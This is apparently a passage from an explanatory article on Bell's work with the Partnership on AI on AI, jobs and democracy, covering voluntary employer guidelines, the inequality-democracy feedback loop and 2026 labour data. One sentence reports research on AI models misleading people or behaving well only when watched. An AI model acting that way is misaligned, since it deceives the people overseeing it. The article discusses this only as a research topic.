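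In June 2026, PAI published two employer case studies, which it introduced in the post *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits*. The employers are probably IBM and EXL, since PAI tagged the post with their names. The project focused on worker participation, the part of the Guidelines closest to Bell's research, rather than testing the full assessment, which includes questions about wages, competitors and other countries.

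PAI also continued its work on the people who label data for AI. Partnership on AI's *AI, Labor, and the Economy* lists 2024 guidance for companies that hire outside vendors to label data. Thalia Khan wrote the post introducing it, along with the later posts on labor transparency and the employee project. Bell oversaw this work but wasn't its named author.

### The objection to voluntary guidance

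One of the sharpest criticisms came from a steering committee member, Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payments company Venmo. In his endorsement, he asked when companies had last put doing the right thing ahead of maximizing profit. The question had led him to read history books to see how societies had forced companies to adopt costly fairness and safety measures.

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020, a month after the committee first met, because it had not seen PAI change the attitudes of its member companies. Its complaint was about PAI as a whole and predated the Guidelines, but they are open to the same criticism because PAI takes corporate money and can't penalize a company that ignores its advice.

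Corporate influence is hard to see in the content of the Guidelines, which ask employers to stay neutral on unions. The problem is enforcement, where the Guidelines are weaker than the plan they replaced. In 2021, PAI wanted commitments that outsiders could verify and considered using an independent certifier, like those for fair trade goods. The 2023 assessment has no score, auditor or public register.

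In its *AI and Shared Prosperity Initiative*, the Partnership on AI (PAI) defends its focus on companies by arguing that they build most of the AI people use and often operate worldwide, while governments usually look after one country. It also argues that a company can't act on good intentions until someone works out what it should do, just as no business could promise to cut emissions before there was a way to measure them. PAI accepts that tools to guide companies aren't enough without a motive to use them. It doesn't want these tools to replace regulation, and it says that a democratic process, not companies, should decide the world's economic future.

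Bell takes a similar view. She told GovAI that workers could collaborate with AI designers and company leaders on tools that benefit all of them. Alongside this cooperation, she wanted stricter American laws on workplace injuries, wages and hours, with heavier fines.

Robert Seamans, a New York University professor who commented on the agenda at the event, was more hopeful about self-regulation. In a survey he and his colleagues ran, about 60% of AI start-ups said they had adopted ethical principles. Those working closely with a large technology company were more likely to have done so, and he suggested that PAI persuade the large companies first. But adopting principles requires little of a start-up, so the survey doesn't show that start-ups would give up profit for workers. Seamans also asked whether governments might buy only from companies that had adopted PAI's framework. Klinova said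 she would love that.

PAI's more recent examples suggest that binding agreements matter. *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), PAI's account of its partner meeting in Geneva, reports that call center wages hadn't kept pace with the productivity gains from AI. Its examples of success are a writers' guild that won protections through collective bargaining and a European banking committee that reviews AI-driven job cuts before they take effect. In both cases, workers or overseers had some power to make an employer listen. PAI says it has tried to support such outcomes through its guidance, but it doesn't claim to have caused them.

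At the same meeting, PAI announced a public tracker where organizations can report what they are doing about responsible AI, and an independent annual report on whether those efforts are working. The tracker and report could restore some of the outside checking that PAI gave up when it dropped the targets, if companies report on jobs and the reviewers can see more than the companies choose to publish.

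## Published arguments about AI, jobs and democracy

Four months after PAI released the Guidelines, Bell and Anton Korinek, the economist who had advised PAI's initiative, published *AI's Economic Peril* in the October 2023 issue of the Journal of Democracy. They argue that AI could widen inequality, which would weaken democracies, and that weaker democracies would then let inequality grow further.

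### How job losses could weaken democracy

Bell and Korinek's argument starts with wages, which most people depend on. If AI can do more of their work, employers may need fewer people or pay them less, and more of the income goes to whoever owns the technology. If a few companies dominate the AI industry, they may collect much of it. The warning is conditional. It applies if "the gains accrue narrowly while human labor loses value," they write in *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), their summary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

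High inequality then harms democracy by giving elites more influence over policy, increasing corruption and populism, and making the public more discontented. A weakened democracy is less able to pass policies that would reduce inequality, so inequality rises again. A shock such as AI displacing large numbers of workers could speed this up, until society settles into a new state with far wider income gaps and less say for ordinary citizens. Bell and Korinek distinguish this danger from deepfakes and misinformation, because it would remain even if nobody used AI to mislead voters.

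They expect "multiplier effects," the economists' term for a change that feeds back on itself. In an invented example, if AI raises some measure of inequality by 10 points, and each extra point weakens democracy enough to add another half point later, the first 10 points lead to 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. If each point adds 0.9 instead, the total is 100. An initial rise *d* with feedback *r* grows to *d*/(1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1, and grows without limit otherwise.

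The size of the danger depends heavily on how strongly rising inequality and weakening democracy reinforce each other, which is very hard to measure. American inequality has risen since around 1980, but voters there still regularly remove governments, so the feedback may be slow. It can also work in the other direction, because reforms that strengthen democracy may reduce inequality, which strengthens democracy further.

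In the short term, Bell and Korinek want to keep human labor valuable. Governments could write research funding rules to favor AI that helps people do their work or creates new jobs. They could also stop taxing employment more heavily than machines. Workers would get more power through unions, collective bargaining and a formal role in decisions about technology. Bell and Korinek consider this especially important in white-collar fields, which they expect AI to disrupt.

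Other proposals concern democracy itself, including secure and accessible elections, public financing of campaigns, and an end to the "revolving door" between government and industry. Bell and Korinek also favor participatory budgeting, in which citizens deliberate over how to spend part of a public budget. Participatory budgeting is clearly linked to Bell's doctorate, since it gives people without credentials a say in decisions that officials often treat as technical.

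For the longer term, Bell and Korinek propose measures against market concentration in the AI industry and ways to share the surplus AI generates. If AI eventually leaves many people without work, governments may have to distribute income other than through wages, and Bell and Korinek warn against requiring people to work to receive social services. These proposals go further than Bell's position at GovAI in 2021, when she thought persuading companies was more likely to succeed than large-scale redistribution.

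Most of these measures need a government willing to act against wealthy interests, and the feedback loop would make such governments rarer. The measures therefore have to come early, when inequality is mild and there is less pressure to pass them, a problem that Bell and Korinek's call for quick action doesn't solve.

### The 2023 interview

Bell had expressed the same worry more informally a few months earlier, in the interview with her former Bridgespan colleague. The Art of Association, a blog on civil society, published the interview before The Fulcrum did. She said people should judge a new technology by what it contributes to humanity or the planet, and that if it contributes nothing, "it's not genuine progress." An essay in the American policy journal Democracy makes a similar argument about economic growth, which its author values only as far as it improves people's lives.

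Bell thought AI could do great damage without being malicious or even superhuman. A very capable system might be indifferent to people, as people are to ants. Bad actors might exploit a less capable one. Or AI might do everything its developers wanted, with nobody misusing it, and still make societies radically more unequal because of failures in human governance. Better engineering can't prevent that last outcome, so she wanted groups outside government and business to get involved.

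Bell wanted community groups involved before the harm happened. Groups such as Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League had campaigned against harmful uses of facial recognition and brought some improvements, but the technology was already in use and they had not fully succeeded. Bell recognized that acting earlier is harder, because community groups are busy and may not know that a technology will affect them. She advised charities that fight poverty to start working on AI and jobs right away, so that they would not be left providing services to people who had lost their jobs to AI.

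Her main example of good practice was the Writers Guild of America, whose members were then on strike in Hollywood. The screenwriters understood what AI might do to their income and their craft, and they had an organization to speak for them. They wanted terms that both they and the studios could accept, rather than a ban.

The writers could also hold up production, an advantage most workers lack. Hardly anyone in Bell's study belonged to a union. Her example of the Driver's Seat, which built tools to help Uber and DoorDash drivers earn more, is more relevant to workers without one. The tools give drivers better information, but they don't oblige the companies to change anything.

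When the interviewer asked whether any AI issue was getting too much attention, Bell said that money was short nearly everywhere, especially for community groups. She named existential risk, the possibility that AI could kill everyone, as an area where there might be "a bit of gold rush." She added that its funding had become uncertain, since one of its major funders was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange had collapsed the previous year.

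*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have given less attention to generative AI's longer-term effects on society than to how AI models mislead people or behave well only when someone is watching. Neither argument establishes that existential risk gets too much money. That depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much good additional funding would do, and Bell did not estimate either.

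### Statements since 2023

The Brookings summary of March 2024 appears to be Bell's most recent substantial public statement on these questions. She was a featured speaker in June 2025 at Horizons, a conference of 1,500 people in New Orleans (Ullian, 2025, *Four Mic-Drop Moments from Horizons 2025*). According to the speaker page in JFF's *On the Record* (2025), testimony to the US Senate has cited her work, but the page doesn't include her remarks. PAI's photograph of her at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that spring isn't accompanied by a speech either.

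PAI itself has taken up the subject, forming a new committee on labor and the economy in 2026. Its members include OpenAI's chief economist, Anthropic's head of economics, and Korinek. Michael George, who now heads the labor program, spoke for the project in PAI's announcement. At the July 2026 workshop in Washington, proposals for the United States that drew support included taxing the wealth AI generates, extending collective bargaining, and providing public services that don't depend on having a job. These resemble what Bell and Korinek proposed, though PAI doesn't attribute any of them to Bell.

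### If AI comes to do nearly all the work

The tax proposal illustrates why steering fails once AI becomes much cheaper than people. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 a year and software that does the same job costs $52,000. An American employer also pays a 7.65% payroll tax on the wage, which brings the clerk's cost to $53,825, so the employer buys the software even though it would be the more expensive option without the tax. Ending that tax would save the clerk's job, but no plausible tax reform would save it if the software's price fell to $5,000 the following year.

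Competition makes restraint even harder. A company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings, while the loss of those people's spending is spread across thousands of other businesses. A company that keeps its staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a serious problem for voluntary guidelines, but less so for the article's proposals, because a tax or a labor law applies to every competitor in the country. However, neither unions nor tax authorities can do much alone about foreign rivals.

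Some leading economists still think it is worth trying to influence the technology. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson took up the idea in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), written for the Hamilton Project at Brookings. There is also some evidence that the way people use AI affects employment. According to Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson reported at Davos in January 2026 that employment had fallen 13% among workers in their early to mid-twenties in occupations exposed to AI, but had grown where they used it to augment their work rather than automate it. The two kinds of occupation may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that employers could have saved the lost jobs by using AI differently.

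Bell and Korinek propose distributing income by means other than wages if AI does nearly all the work. That would meet people's material needs, but it may not give them everything a job did. In Mounk's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, the labor economist David Autor discusses why money can't compensate workers for lost dignity. He and Mounk draw on the "China shock," the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports.

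Someone would also have to ensure that the payments continued. OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and a new tax system, but *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* is skeptical that such promises would hold. That doubt is reasonable, because workers whom nobody needs can't threaten to strike, and so lose one of their main ways of holding companies and governments to a promise. Most of their remaining power would be the vote. In the extreme case, this makes the article's democratic reforms more important than its labor policies, and governments would have to adopt those reforms before the jobs disappeared.

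Participants at PAI's workshop had similar concerns. They considered a "fast" future in which jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear, and many worried that their proposals might not be enough. Some groups wanted triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically. According to the Partnership on AI, others replied that governments had historically prepared for such crises only after one forced them to.

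### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Many economists and policy researchers think the more dramatic warnings go further than the evidence supports. Columbia University's school of public affairs reviewed several of them and found limited evidence for their timelines (Columbia SIPA, 2026). The warnings included a prediction by Microsoft's AI chief in early 2026 that AI could displace all white-collar jobs within 18 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

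The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Adjustment* points out that people have feared mass unemployment whenever a powerful technology appeared, and that labor markets eventually adapted. It forecasts that AI will affect about 40% of jobs, but the effect can be an improvement. Forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, according to *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026).

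Korinek answers the historical argument by comparing the arrival of AI that matches humans in general to the start of the Industrial Age. That change ended the "Malthusian" era, when population growth used up most gains in output. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, quotes him as saying that such AI would "usher in a new economic era." If he is right, the way workers adapted to industrial machines is a poor guide to what would happen next, because those machines always left people plenty of other work to do. The historical argument is still strong against anyone who predicts a date.

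It matters less for Bell and Korinek, who gave none and whose argument doesn't require mass unemployment. Wages can stagnate and jobs can become insecure while nearly everyone is working. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a "slow" future in which underemployment and unstable incomes spread without the headline unemployment that would prompt a government to respond.

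Wealth can also buy political influence before any jobs disappear. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* connects the high cost of computing to concentrated capital and to the technology industry's growing interest in controlling its own regulators. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Journal of Democracy, 2025) warns that concentrated wealth and power could leave only a façade of democratic rule. These effects could start the feedback loop even if the forecasts about jobs are wrong.

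### American jobs in 2026

According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, Amodei has also warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. A rise that large would be hard to miss, but slower changes might not show up in the unemployment rate.

The unemployment rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted an office job but now waits tables counts as employed, and one who has given up looking for work is left out of the rate entirely.

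AI was the leading reason American employers gave for job cuts in every month of the first half of 2026. They blamed it for more than 100,000 cuts in that time, nearly double the total for all of 2025. Layoff announcements are hard to interpret, however, and Partnership on AI notes a dispute over "AI-washing," in which companies blame AI for layoffs that correct their earlier overhiring.

Layoff counts also leave out people whom companies never hired. Brynjolfsson's finding about young workers may partly reflect such missing hires, which would be a problem for the remedies Bell favors, because unions and consultation mostly protect people who already have jobs. The Writers Guild could bargain for its members, but a graduate without a job has no employer to bargain with and no union to join. Training might do more for that graduate. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb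 Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes a new nonprofit, backed by about two dozen large companies and philanthropies, that aims to help Americans train for and move into new work, though this will work only if companies hire them afterward.
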